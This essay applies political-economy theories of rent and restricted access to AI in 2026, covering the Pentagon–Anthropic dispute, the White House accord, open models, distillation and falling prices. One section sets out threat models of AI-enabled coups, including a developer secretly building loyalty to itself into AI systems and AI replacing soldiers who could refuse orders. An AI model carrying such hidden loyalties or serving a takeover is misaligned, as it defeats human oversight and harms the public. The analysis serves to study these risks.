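Suppose two equally strong armed factions control a country's trade and let nobody else take part. They earn $100 million a year in rent and split it evenly. If they fought, the war would destroy $40 million of the rent, the winner would take the remaining $60 million, and each side would spend $10 million on fighting. With an even chance of winning, each faction could expect $20 million from war, which is $30 million in rent minus $10 million in fighting costs. Each gets $50 million from peace, so neither has a reason to attack.

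Now suppose the factions let anyone trade, and competition reduces the total rent to $20 million, or $10 million each. The winner of a war could close the market again and take $60 million. War is still worth $20 million to each faction, which is now more than the $10 million it gets from peace, so opening the market has made fighting attractive.

*Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, an earlier working paper by North, Wallis and colleagues, argues that a coalition restricts entry mainly to keep peace among its factions. Violence reduces the rents that factions receive, so they prefer peace most of the time, but these rents are large and stable only if competition is limited.

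The shares also have to reflect each faction's strength. If one of the two factions received only $15 million of the $100 million, it would do better by fighting. When a weak faction grows stronger, the coalition has to give it more or risk a war.

### From personal privileges to rights

In a limited-access order, privileges are usually personal. A ruler might let a merchant import salt because the merchant is an ally, and the next ruler could cancel the permission. An impersonal right belongs to anyone who meets a general condition, regardless of who is in power.

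North, Wallis and Weingast (2009), in *The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders*, argue that societies open up in two steps. Members of the coalition first replace personal privileges with impersonal rights among themselves, and later extend those rights to everyone else. Three "doorstep conditions" make the first step possible:

- The law protects members of the elite from one another and from the ruler.
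- Elites can form organizations that outlive their founders, and the state itself outlives its current leaders.
- Political leaders have unified control of the military.

Each condition weakens the case for keeping people out. If courts enforce a merchant's contracts, the merchant can trade with strangers and may gain from letting more of them into the market. A company that outlives its owner can keep long-term promises. And once no faction has its own army, the government doesn't need to pay factions to stay peaceful. But a society can meet all three conditions and still not open up.

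Banking in New York shows the difference between a privilege and a right. In the early nineteenth century, a bank needed a charter from the state legislature, and the party in power gave many charters to its supporters. An 1838 law let anyone who met published conditions open a bank. New York held elections throughout this period, so elections alone had not stopped politicians from giving economic privileges to their supporters.

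### Two other theories of who gets rents

In 1993, the economist Mancur Olson started from a single ruler instead of a coalition. In his account, a roving bandit takes everything a village has, because another bandit will take whatever is left. A stationary bandit, who controls the village and expects to stay, takes less and protects the villagers from other thieves. If the harvest is worth $100, a bandit who seizes all of it once gets $100, while one who takes $30 a year for ten years gets $300. Olson's ruler wants subjects to be productive and will let more people do business if that increases revenue.

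The economist Mushtaq Khan developed a third approach, called political settlements. Khan argues that rents go to groups with "holding power", the ability to keep up a conflict and harm opponents, and that formal rules last only if they suit these groups. Khan also thinks some rents are useful, such as the support a government gives a new industry on condition that it becomes competitive.

| | North, Wallis and Weingast | Olson | Khan |
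|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A coalition | One secure ruler | Groups bargaining with one another |
| Who gets access | Members whose support the coalition needs | Whoever produces the most revenue | Whoever can impose the highest costs |
| When access widens | When members gain from having impersonal rights | When more users bring in more revenue | When an excluded group becomes more powerful |

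North, Wallis and Weingast's theory makes four predictions about AI that can be checked against the events of 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access depends on who you are | Officials choose organizations because of their connections | Anyone who meets general criteria gets in |
| Loyalty is rewarded | Critics lose access or contracts | Critics are treated like everyone else |
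| Insiders get secure rights first | Insiders can enforce their access and outsiders can't | Neither can, or both can |
| The coalition resists entry | Members try to keep restrictions in place | Members try to end them |

### Choosing partners

Unpublished criteria make personal favors possible. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models or its list of trusted partners. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework is said to cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the company briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Officials from several parts of the administration will review the models, so it may also be hard to tell who is responsible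 for a decision.

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of how a president could abuse this arrangement. Before an election, the administration could secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not. In the last weeks of the campaign, Republicans could then use a stronger model to find weaknesses in their own computer systems, write campaign software or analyze voters, while Democrats relied on an older one. The Center also imagines a president who delays a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

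No public evidence suggests that either has happened. The June executive order would give the excluded party no right to a place on the list. The party could still argue in court that the government had discriminated against it because of its politics, but only if it knew it had been excluded. The example is therefore a better argument against secrecy than against partner lists in general.

Anthropic's choices fit the first prediction less well. It also selected its first partners without detailed published criteria, but many of them maintain software that much of the world depends on. Choosing a water company because it supplies water, rather than because its owner supports the president, applies an impersonal criterion, even if an unwritten one. By October, Anthropic had published its conditions for the two lower levels of access, which brought its approach closer to that of New York's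 banking law, although it can still withdraw access at its discretion.

### The conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence that the government punishes disloyalty comes from a dispute over a military contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the surveillance would violate people's rights and that current models aren't reliable enough for such weapons.

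On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The next day, OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress.

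Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Anthropic won on four of its five claims. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for defending its position in public. Hegseth and Trump had linked the designation to the company's statements, and an internal Pentagon memo cited the company's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and had given the company no chance to correct the mistake.

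In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. It said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), so it didn't need to find that the company had bad intentions. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

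On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the Pentagon reached its conclusion before it had reasons. Hegseth announced the designation four days before making the formal determination that was supposed to justify it. The officials warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". On November 18, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s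 Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

The attempt to cut Anthropic off from other companies went much further than changing suppliers. Together with the memo and the public statements, it is strong evidence of punishment, even though the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon also had a technical concern. A customer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can normally buy from someone else, so changing suppliers alone would not show that the government rewards loyalty. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to make that change, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the Pentagon planned to stop using Anthropic's products by September 30.

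There is much less evidence that the government rewarded OpenAI for being more cooperative. Four months after OpenAI signed its military contract, the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The public waited 13 days for that model, while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. The government didn't order OpenAI to withdraw a model already in use, but OpenAI still didn't get an unrestricted launch, despite its good relations with the government.

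The Pentagon also remained interested in Mythos while calling its developer, Anthropic, a risk, according to the former officials' brief. Khan's theory explains this better than loyalty alone does. Anthropic had holding power because it controlled a model the government wanted, so excluding the company completely would have hurt the government too.

### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined Trump at the White House to sign the September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Leaders of the five other companies signed the one-page document too.

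At first sight, the accord resembles a ruling coalition, since the president and six powerful companies agreed among themselves on how to run a valuable technology. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text allows these steps to become law later. If that happened, the signatories would have helped write rules that their future competitors had to follow.

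But the accord gives its members duties and no new rights. It doesn't promise them early access to anything or protect them from another export order. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't establish who will choose the auditors or what standards the auditors will use.

Companies that were left out also seem to have lost little. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and two executives from the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No public report suggests that their companies lost access to compute, models or government contracts as a result. In a limited-access order, a coalition can keep its members loyal only if membership is worth something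 to them.

There is little support here for the third prediction, that insiders get secure rights before outsiders. The signatories have no such rights against the government, and Anthropic's trusted partners have none against Anthropic. Newcomers got published rules first, at the lower levels of access, while the original partners moved into the level where Anthropic still reviews applications individually.

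The first two doorstep conditions help explain why access is still insecure. The United States has courts and long-lived companies, but its arrangements for reviewing AI models rest on an executive order, a secret framework and a voluntary accord, all of which the next president could abandon. A company that planned its launches around them would depend on the current administration much as a merchant once depended on a ruler.

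### Restrictions that ended within weeks

Anthropic and OpenAI both opposed the restrictions of June 2026, whereas a coalition of partners and developers that profited from exclusive access would be expected to try to prolong them. Anthropic disputed the order against its models, and OpenAI pressed for permission to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. The government agreed in both cases within three weeks. By November, Mythos had many more vetted users than it had first partners, and they were paying far less than those partners had.

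Olson's theory explains this more easily. A developer resembles a stationary bandit in that it expects to be in business next year and collects money from every user. Once it has built a model, each paying customer adds revenue as long as the developer has enough chips. Limiting access to a secret list of partners excludes most of those customers. North, Wallis and Weingast would expect the coalition to protect the value of membership, but these developers were willing to reduce that value to sell more.

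The government's own interest is less clear. If it lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, the episode looks like ordinary safety regulation. If it did so because companies complained or foreign competitors were catching up, Khan's theory fits better, since powerful companies or outside events would have made the restrictions harder to maintain.

The treatment of open-weight models is also ambiguous. Nolan reports that the framework appears to leave them out. Their developers therefore face fewer delays, which may help new companies catch up, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has approved them. The exemption suggests that officials are not trying to keep competitors out, although government approval could unintentionally have that effect by giving closed models an advantage.

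### Where the theory fits badly

North, Wallis and Weingast wanted to explain how societies control violence. A ruler in a limited-access order gives privileges to the groups that could do the most damage, whereas Anthropic gave access to Mythos mainly to organizations that could be harmed the most, such as power and water companies. Peace doesn't depend on the loyalty of the organizations with access, and JPMorganChase, for example, would not resort to violence if it lost Mythos.

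The Pentagon dispute comes closer to the theory's subject, because it was partly about who decides how the military uses force. The appeals court feared that a private company could prevent the armed forces from carrying out a task. Judge Lin saw a government punishing a company for its opinions. But both concerns are about the government's relationship with a powerful supplier, and neither involves rival armed groups.

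The United States also has the institutions that *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) associates with open societies, including elections, constitutional limits on government and impartial courts. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon and win in one court, which would be much harder for a merchant who had offended a king. Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November 2026, so control over AI access had not protected it from voters. But a country with elections can still contain systems of political favors, as New York's bank charters show. AI access may be becoming one of them, though an unfair partner list would not by itself make the whole country a limited-access order.

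Competition between developers also weakens the comparison. Members of a stable coalition share rents and avoid attacking one another, but Anthropic and OpenAI undercut each other's prices, refuse each other service and court the same customers. They sometimes want the same thing from the government, but so do companies in most industries.

A change of government would allow a better test. If partner lists shifted toward the new president's supporters while the technical requirements stayed the same, access would look like a political reward. If most partners kept their places, they would more likely have been chosen for their usefulness to security. This comparison would require the government to publish its partner lists from before and after the change.

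### Exclusive access as a way to seize power

In limited-access orders, factions share rents because none can rule alone. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and both can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take over without their cooperation.

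In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson describes three ways AI could enable a coup. In the first, a head of state openly fills the military and civil service with AI systems that obey only that leader. In the second, a developer secretly builds loyalty to itself into systems that others use. In the third, a few people have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or design weapons. Davidson estimates the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. No such coup has ever happened, so this estimate is a judgment that mainly reflects how seriously Davidson takes the risk.

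In the earlier example of two factions, peace gave each faction $50 million. If AI let one of them win for certain and reduced the damage from war to $20 million, war would be worth $80 million − $10 million = $70 million to that faction. It would then have no reason to keep sharing.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from the month after Mythos was announced, argues that the model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. That is plausible for an attack on a power grid, which used to need a team of skilled hackers. Holding political power is much harder, because a group that turned off the electricity would still need people to obey it, and in 2026 AI systems could not replace an army or a police force.

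Anthropic's two conditions for the Pentagon limited the use of AI to replace people in these roles. A soldier can refuse to fire on civilians, and an analyst can refuse to spy on the president's opponents, but an AI system without such limits can't be relied on to refuse. However, a company that can build limits into military AI also has power over the military, and Davidson's second path involves a developer abusing that power. If either the Pentagon or the developer decided on the limits alone, one of these two risks would remain.

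The length of a lead also matters. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5, with more safeguards, two months later. A two-month lead may be long enough to find many software flaws but is probably too short to take over a country, unless AI progress becomes so fast that models improve hugely in that time. The lead may be longer than release dates suggest, because developers can use their models internally first. Nolan reports that the White House framework would limit employees' use of a model during the government's review. That would reduce the developer's exclusive access but increase the government's for up to 30 days.

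One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* raised a different objection, that working to stop coups could do harm. A human takeover might end the race to build AI and so prevent a worse takeover by AI systems themselves. If a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a measure that prevented ten coups would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one additional AI takeover. A reply accepted that such side effects matter but argued that they vary. For example, a government worried about coups might demand more audits of AI systems, which could reduce both risks. The one-to-ten ratio is only an assumption, and the calculation does not account for who would have to live under the coup.

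### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict a slower and less violent change. They compare AI to oil. A government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. They argue that AI could have the same effect in any country. Companies would first replace junior employees and then more senior ones. As AI produced more of the economy's income, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people, and people would lose the power to bargain by withholding their work.

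This removes the assumption behind Olson's stationary bandit, a ruler who protects villagers only because their harvest pays his taxes. If machines brought in the harvest, he could neglect the villagers without losing revenue.

Economists and political scientists disagree about how strongly oil affects democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries can mislead, since oil-rich countries may have been less democratic before they found oil. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after governments took control of the oil from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway remained democratic after finding oil, which Drago and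 Laine attribute to the strong institutions it already had.

Andersen and Ross's explanation matters for AI because private companies, rather than governments, receive most of the income from models and chips. The US government gets its share mainly through taxes, and in 2024 individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so it still depended heavily on people having jobs. AI companies also depend on people, both as engineers to build their systems and as customers with enough money to buy them. Drago and Laine write about a future in which that dependence has largely gone. A growing share of tax revenue from AI companies and a shrinking share from wages would be an early sign that they are right.

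## What copying, distillation and falling prices do to the rent

A country can earn money from an oil field for decades, partly because nobody can copy the oil. But a thief can copy a model's weights, and a competitor can train on the model's answers or build something equally good. Even if none of this happens, the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Drago and Laine's comparison with oil therefore fits the AI industry as a whole better than it fits any single model.

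### Why weights are unlike land, licenses and minerals

Economists developed their theories of rent from assets that stay scarce. David Ricardo argued in the nineteenth century that owners of fertile land earn a rent because nobody can make more such land. The import licenses Krueger studied were valuable because importers couldn't legally bring in goods without one. If a squatter occupies the land or a smuggler forges a license, the state can usually undo the damage, and the owner's rent recovers.

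A developer relies on secrecy, security and contracts to protect its model weights, and none of these can undo a leak. If someone publishes the weights, a court can punish that person and order websites to delete them, but nobody can find every copy that people have downloaded. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

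In the economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of mining, an owner who expects higher prices can leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. A developer can't save a finished model like this, because competitors keep improving theirs.

### How a lead wears away

To steal a model, someone has to copy a very large file without being noticed. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so copying them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or two weeks if the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. The lower limit gives guards more time to notice. But every data center that runs a model needs the weights, so each new site is another place to protect. Leicht advises countries that want American models to improve the security of their data centers first.

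A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, and gets only one version of it. The thief also has a reason to keep the weights secret, because publishing them would let any company with enough chips offer the same model. A theft might therefore turn a monopoly into a market with two sellers, while publication would reduce the rent far more.

A competitor can distill a model without a break-in by buying the model's answers and training its own model on them. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million tokens, while building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation costs more than the answers alone, because the competitor also needs a good model to start from, chips for training and enough accounts to avoid the developer's limits. The copy may do badly on tasks that the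 requests didn't cover.

Musk's testimony is direct evidence that one American developer distilled another's models. Leicht cites multiple reports that distillation also helped DeepSeek and other developers that trail the leaders by six to nine months. How much it helped is unclear, because these companies also do original research. According to Leicht, many employees of the leading developers think usage rules and monitoring can easily stop distillation. If they are right, distillation should become less of a threat.

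Security and monitoring can't stop a competitor from making the same discoveries independently. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic led with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. A 22-point lead means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, with 1,424 points, would win about 39% of its comparisons with the leader.

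Anthropic's restricted models have faced the same pressure. Its security researchers tested how often several models could take full control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it. In the results, quoted by Willison (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of trials and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is only one test, and outsiders can't tell how much Z.ai learned from other companies' models and how much it worked out itself.

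### How far behind open models are

An open model that matches a closed one limits what the closed model's developer can charge. Researchers usually measure how far an open model trails closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, have tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers the newer GLM-5.3. The newsletter Interconnects gave a rough estimate for Kimi K3 when the model came out in July.

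| Ability tested | Open model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3 | Perhaps 3–5 | Interconnects |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Assembling furniture, judged from photos | Best open models, September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |

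The gap doesn't seem to be closing steadily. Stanford HAI reports that it closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Epoch AI put the overall gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than earlier open models, which had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened since.

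A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference between the models on sale today. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) makes the same distinction for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index. That matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 had already reached 60.

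The gap in months is roughly how long a developer can sell an ability before a free version appears, and the gap in points is what customers give up by choosing the free version now. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. If so, many customers would give up little by switching.

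### What a 13-fold fall does to revenue

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The Epoch AI study it summarizes identified, at different dates, the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

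Suppose a developer sells one ability and never improves it. Customers can always switch to the cheapest model that is equally good, so the developer has to match its price. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, each month's price is this fraction of the one before:

r = 13^(−1/12) ≈ 0.808

That is a fall of about 19% a month. If customers buy the same amount every month and the first month brings in *R*, lifetime revenue is:

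R + rR + r²R + … = R/(1 − r) ≈ 5.2R

The developer therefore earns about 5.2 times its first month's revenue over the ability's whole life, and 92% of that comes in the first year. If the price falls continuously, including during the first month, the total equals about 4.7 months of sales at the launch price.

The result depends on how fast prices fall and whether customers buy more when prices drop. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new ability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites research showing that the cost of solving math problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold on another. Sales volume matters at least as much as price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in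 a year, so the table includes a case in which sales grow at that rate.

| Annual fall in price | Annual growth in volume | Monthly fall in revenue | Lifetime revenue as a multiple of the first month's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | None | 30% | 3.3 |
| 13-fold | None | 19% | 5.2 |
| 5-fold | None | 13% | 8.0 |
| 13-fold | 4.6-fold | 8% | 12 |
| 13-fold | 13-fold | None | Unlimited |

Rent also depends on costs, not only on revenue. The hypothetical developer described earlier pays $64 an hour for chips and collects $100 from users, for a margin of $36 in the first month. If prices fall but each chip-hour produces no more answers, the margin drops to $17 in the second month and $1 in the third, for a lifetime total of 1.5 times the first month's margin. After that, the developer would lose money on every request. If its costs fall as fast as its prices, it keeps 36% of its revenue, and its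 lifetime margin is 5.2 times the first month's. A developer can therefore keep earning from an old ability only if it finds cheaper ways to provide it.

The calculation assumes that prices follow costs, which may not be true. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have used investors' money to sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices. When that money runs out, prices could fall more slowly or even rise. Another commenter argued that the cost of finished work falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a benchmark score, because businesses still pay for retries and for people to check the results. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally useful at work.

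If prices do fall this fast, a developer that holds back a finished model for 60 days while competitors keep lowering the price loses about a third of the revenue the model would have earned. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 would have cost the company up to 9%, less whatever the preview partners paid. Both figures assume that the ability would have earned its revenue without further improvement. Losses this large help explain why a developer might oppose even a short government restriction.

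### Why the newest model can keep its premium

A developer can avoid most of this decline by releasing better models. If each new model restores the original launch price, a developer that releases one every three months earns 82% of that price on average. One that releases every six months earns 63%, and one that releases once a year earns 40%. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable, its best public model, about every three months or sooner.

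But the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times. A developer may therefore charge a high premium and still earn little rent, because it has to spend the premium on the next model, whereas a landowner can stop investing and still collect rent for years.

Leicht expects security concerns, US government involvement and limited compute to keep the newest models scarce even as older ones become cheap. On compute, Leicht argues that an ordinary software company like Microsoft wants as many customers as it can get because serving another one costs little, whereas serving another customer with a frontier model takes chips, and demand for chips still exceeds supply. Leicht expects a model as capable as Mythos to be very cheap within a year, but doesn't expect Mythos's successor to cost less than Mythos did.

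Anthropic's prices have since fallen, including the 68% fall in the price per token of its restricted model. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on many tasks. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million produced, 60% less than Fable 5.1. However, a newer model may use more tokens on each task, so a customer's bill can rise even when the price per token falls.

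Competition limits the premium. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But a developer whose costs fall can cut prices without giving up its profit. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are therefore less of a threat than they seem. Closed developers also keep finding cheaper ways to provide older abilities, so an open model has to compete with their latest small model as well as last year's large one.

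### When second best is worth little

Leicht argues that falling prices don't help users who need the best model rather than a good enough one. A company may need a better model than its competitors have, and a defender may need one at least as good as the attacker's.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker's model finds 90 of them, and the defender's older model finds 80 of the same 90. If the defender repairs all 80, the attacker still has ten ways in. The older model may cost a tenth as much, but the saving won't cover the damage from a serious attack. With the attacker's model, the defender could have found and repaired all 90. Those last ten repairs are valuable enough that the newer model's developer can charge a high premium for a small improvement.

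Much other work isn't a contest, and once a model reviews contracts well enough, a slightly better one may not be worth paying more for. Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Claude to its own model, which it built from Alibaba's open Qwen model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its technology chief said companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has invested in, built a new model on Kimi K3.

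Some companies use both American and Chinese models. DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American supplier and send routine analysis to cheaper Chinese open models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies switched mainly because the best American models were expensive, and that erratic US policy made the problem worse. He also warned that China might stop foreigners from getting its newest models. A company that relies on open weights would then keep the version it had downloaded but might get no more updates.

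Even in cybersecurity, a model behind the frontier can be good enough for an attacker. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacker's advantage here comes from acting before users get the update, so a defender might gain more from delivering updates faster than from using a stronger model.

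### A club with crowded machines

Weights are non-rival but chip time isn't, so a model that a developer serves online is only partly rival. James Buchanan studied this kind of good in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). His standard example is a swimming pool. Each new member reduces what the others pay for the pool, but also makes it more crowded. A club should admit people until the added crowding outweighs the savings for its members.

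Suppose a group of companies shares a model that costs $1 billion a year to develop, and runs it on a fixed number of chips. Each company that joins slows the service a little, which costs every member $1,000 a year in lost time. With *n* members, each one bears a total cost of:

$1,000,000,000/n + $1,000 × n

| Members | Share of development | Cost of crowding | Total for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
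| 500 | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 2,000 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |

The best size is 1,000 members. Beyond that, members would want to stop admitting companies even if they had no wish to harm those left out. If the club had four times as many chips, crowding would cost each member only $250 for every company in the club. The best size would then rise to 2,000, and each member would pay $1 million plus a share of the cost of the new chips.

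Crowding is an innocent explanation for some refusals. When Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions to K3 in July, it protected its existing customers from slower service, as a full club does when it stops admitting members. If Buchanan's theory applies, Moonshot should reopen sales when it gets more chips. A developer that excludes people to preserve its customers' advantage would keep sales closed even with more chips.

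A company with leaked weights can start another club without paying for development, but it needs its own chips. If half of the 1,000 members leave for the new club, the cost of crowding falls to $0.5 million for each remaining member of the old one, but each one's share of development doubles to $2 million. Their total cost rises from $2 million to $2.5 million each, so more of them may leave. A leak can therefore break up the club that paid for the model without reducing overall crowding.

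Buchanan assumed that members run the club for their own benefit, whereas a developer runs its service for profit and may charge more than its costs. He also assumed that members use the pool equally. One AI customer may send a million times as many requests as another, so a price per token controls crowding better than a limit on the number of members.

### Why Nvidia pays for free models

A company can profit from making models free if it sells something else. Nvidia, which sells chips, has disclosed in regulatory filings that it will spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models. It has also reportedly committed $13 billion to Hugging Face and $7 billion to a project at Poolside, a model developer.

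In the cluster example, free weights would let competitors eliminate the $36 an hour that the developer earned above the $64 it paid for chips. If chips are plentiful, the price to users falls toward $64. If chips are scarce, companies that want to run the model bid against one another for machines, and the rental price can rise toward $100. Chip owners then collect the margin the developer lost, and Nvidia can charge them more for new chips.

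The $26 billion comes to $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia kept 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, a hypothetical figure, it would need about $7.4 billion a year in additional sales to cover the cost. The spending also protects Nvidia from depending on a few large customers. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic uses both. If a handful of closed developers served most of the world's users, they could demand lower prices from Nvidia or move to other chips. Open models let thousands of smaller companies become buyers.

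Nvidia can't keep all of these benefits, because open models also run on its competitors' chips. Z.ai's instructions for GLM-5.3, for example, cover Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia has also discussed a very large investment in OpenAI, a closed developer. Supporting both open and closed developers makes sense for a company that earns money whenever someone runs a model on its chips.

Chinese developers have other reasons to publish weights. They have fewer chips, and publishing lets other companies serve customers they would have to turn away. A free model can also attract foreign users who wouldn't send their data to a server in China. Bresnick adds that open models support China's claim to be a responsible provider of public goods. Developers can publish for these reasons without giving up all income from their models, and some now use licenses to keep part of it.

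### How a license adds a gate

Custom licenses were common for open models until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or a similar license. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models of 2026, both came with additional conditions.

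*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, an open-weight developer, first held back GLM-5.3's weights while vetted security partners tested the model. Z.ai had promised to publish the weights two weeks after launch and did so on August 25, three days early.

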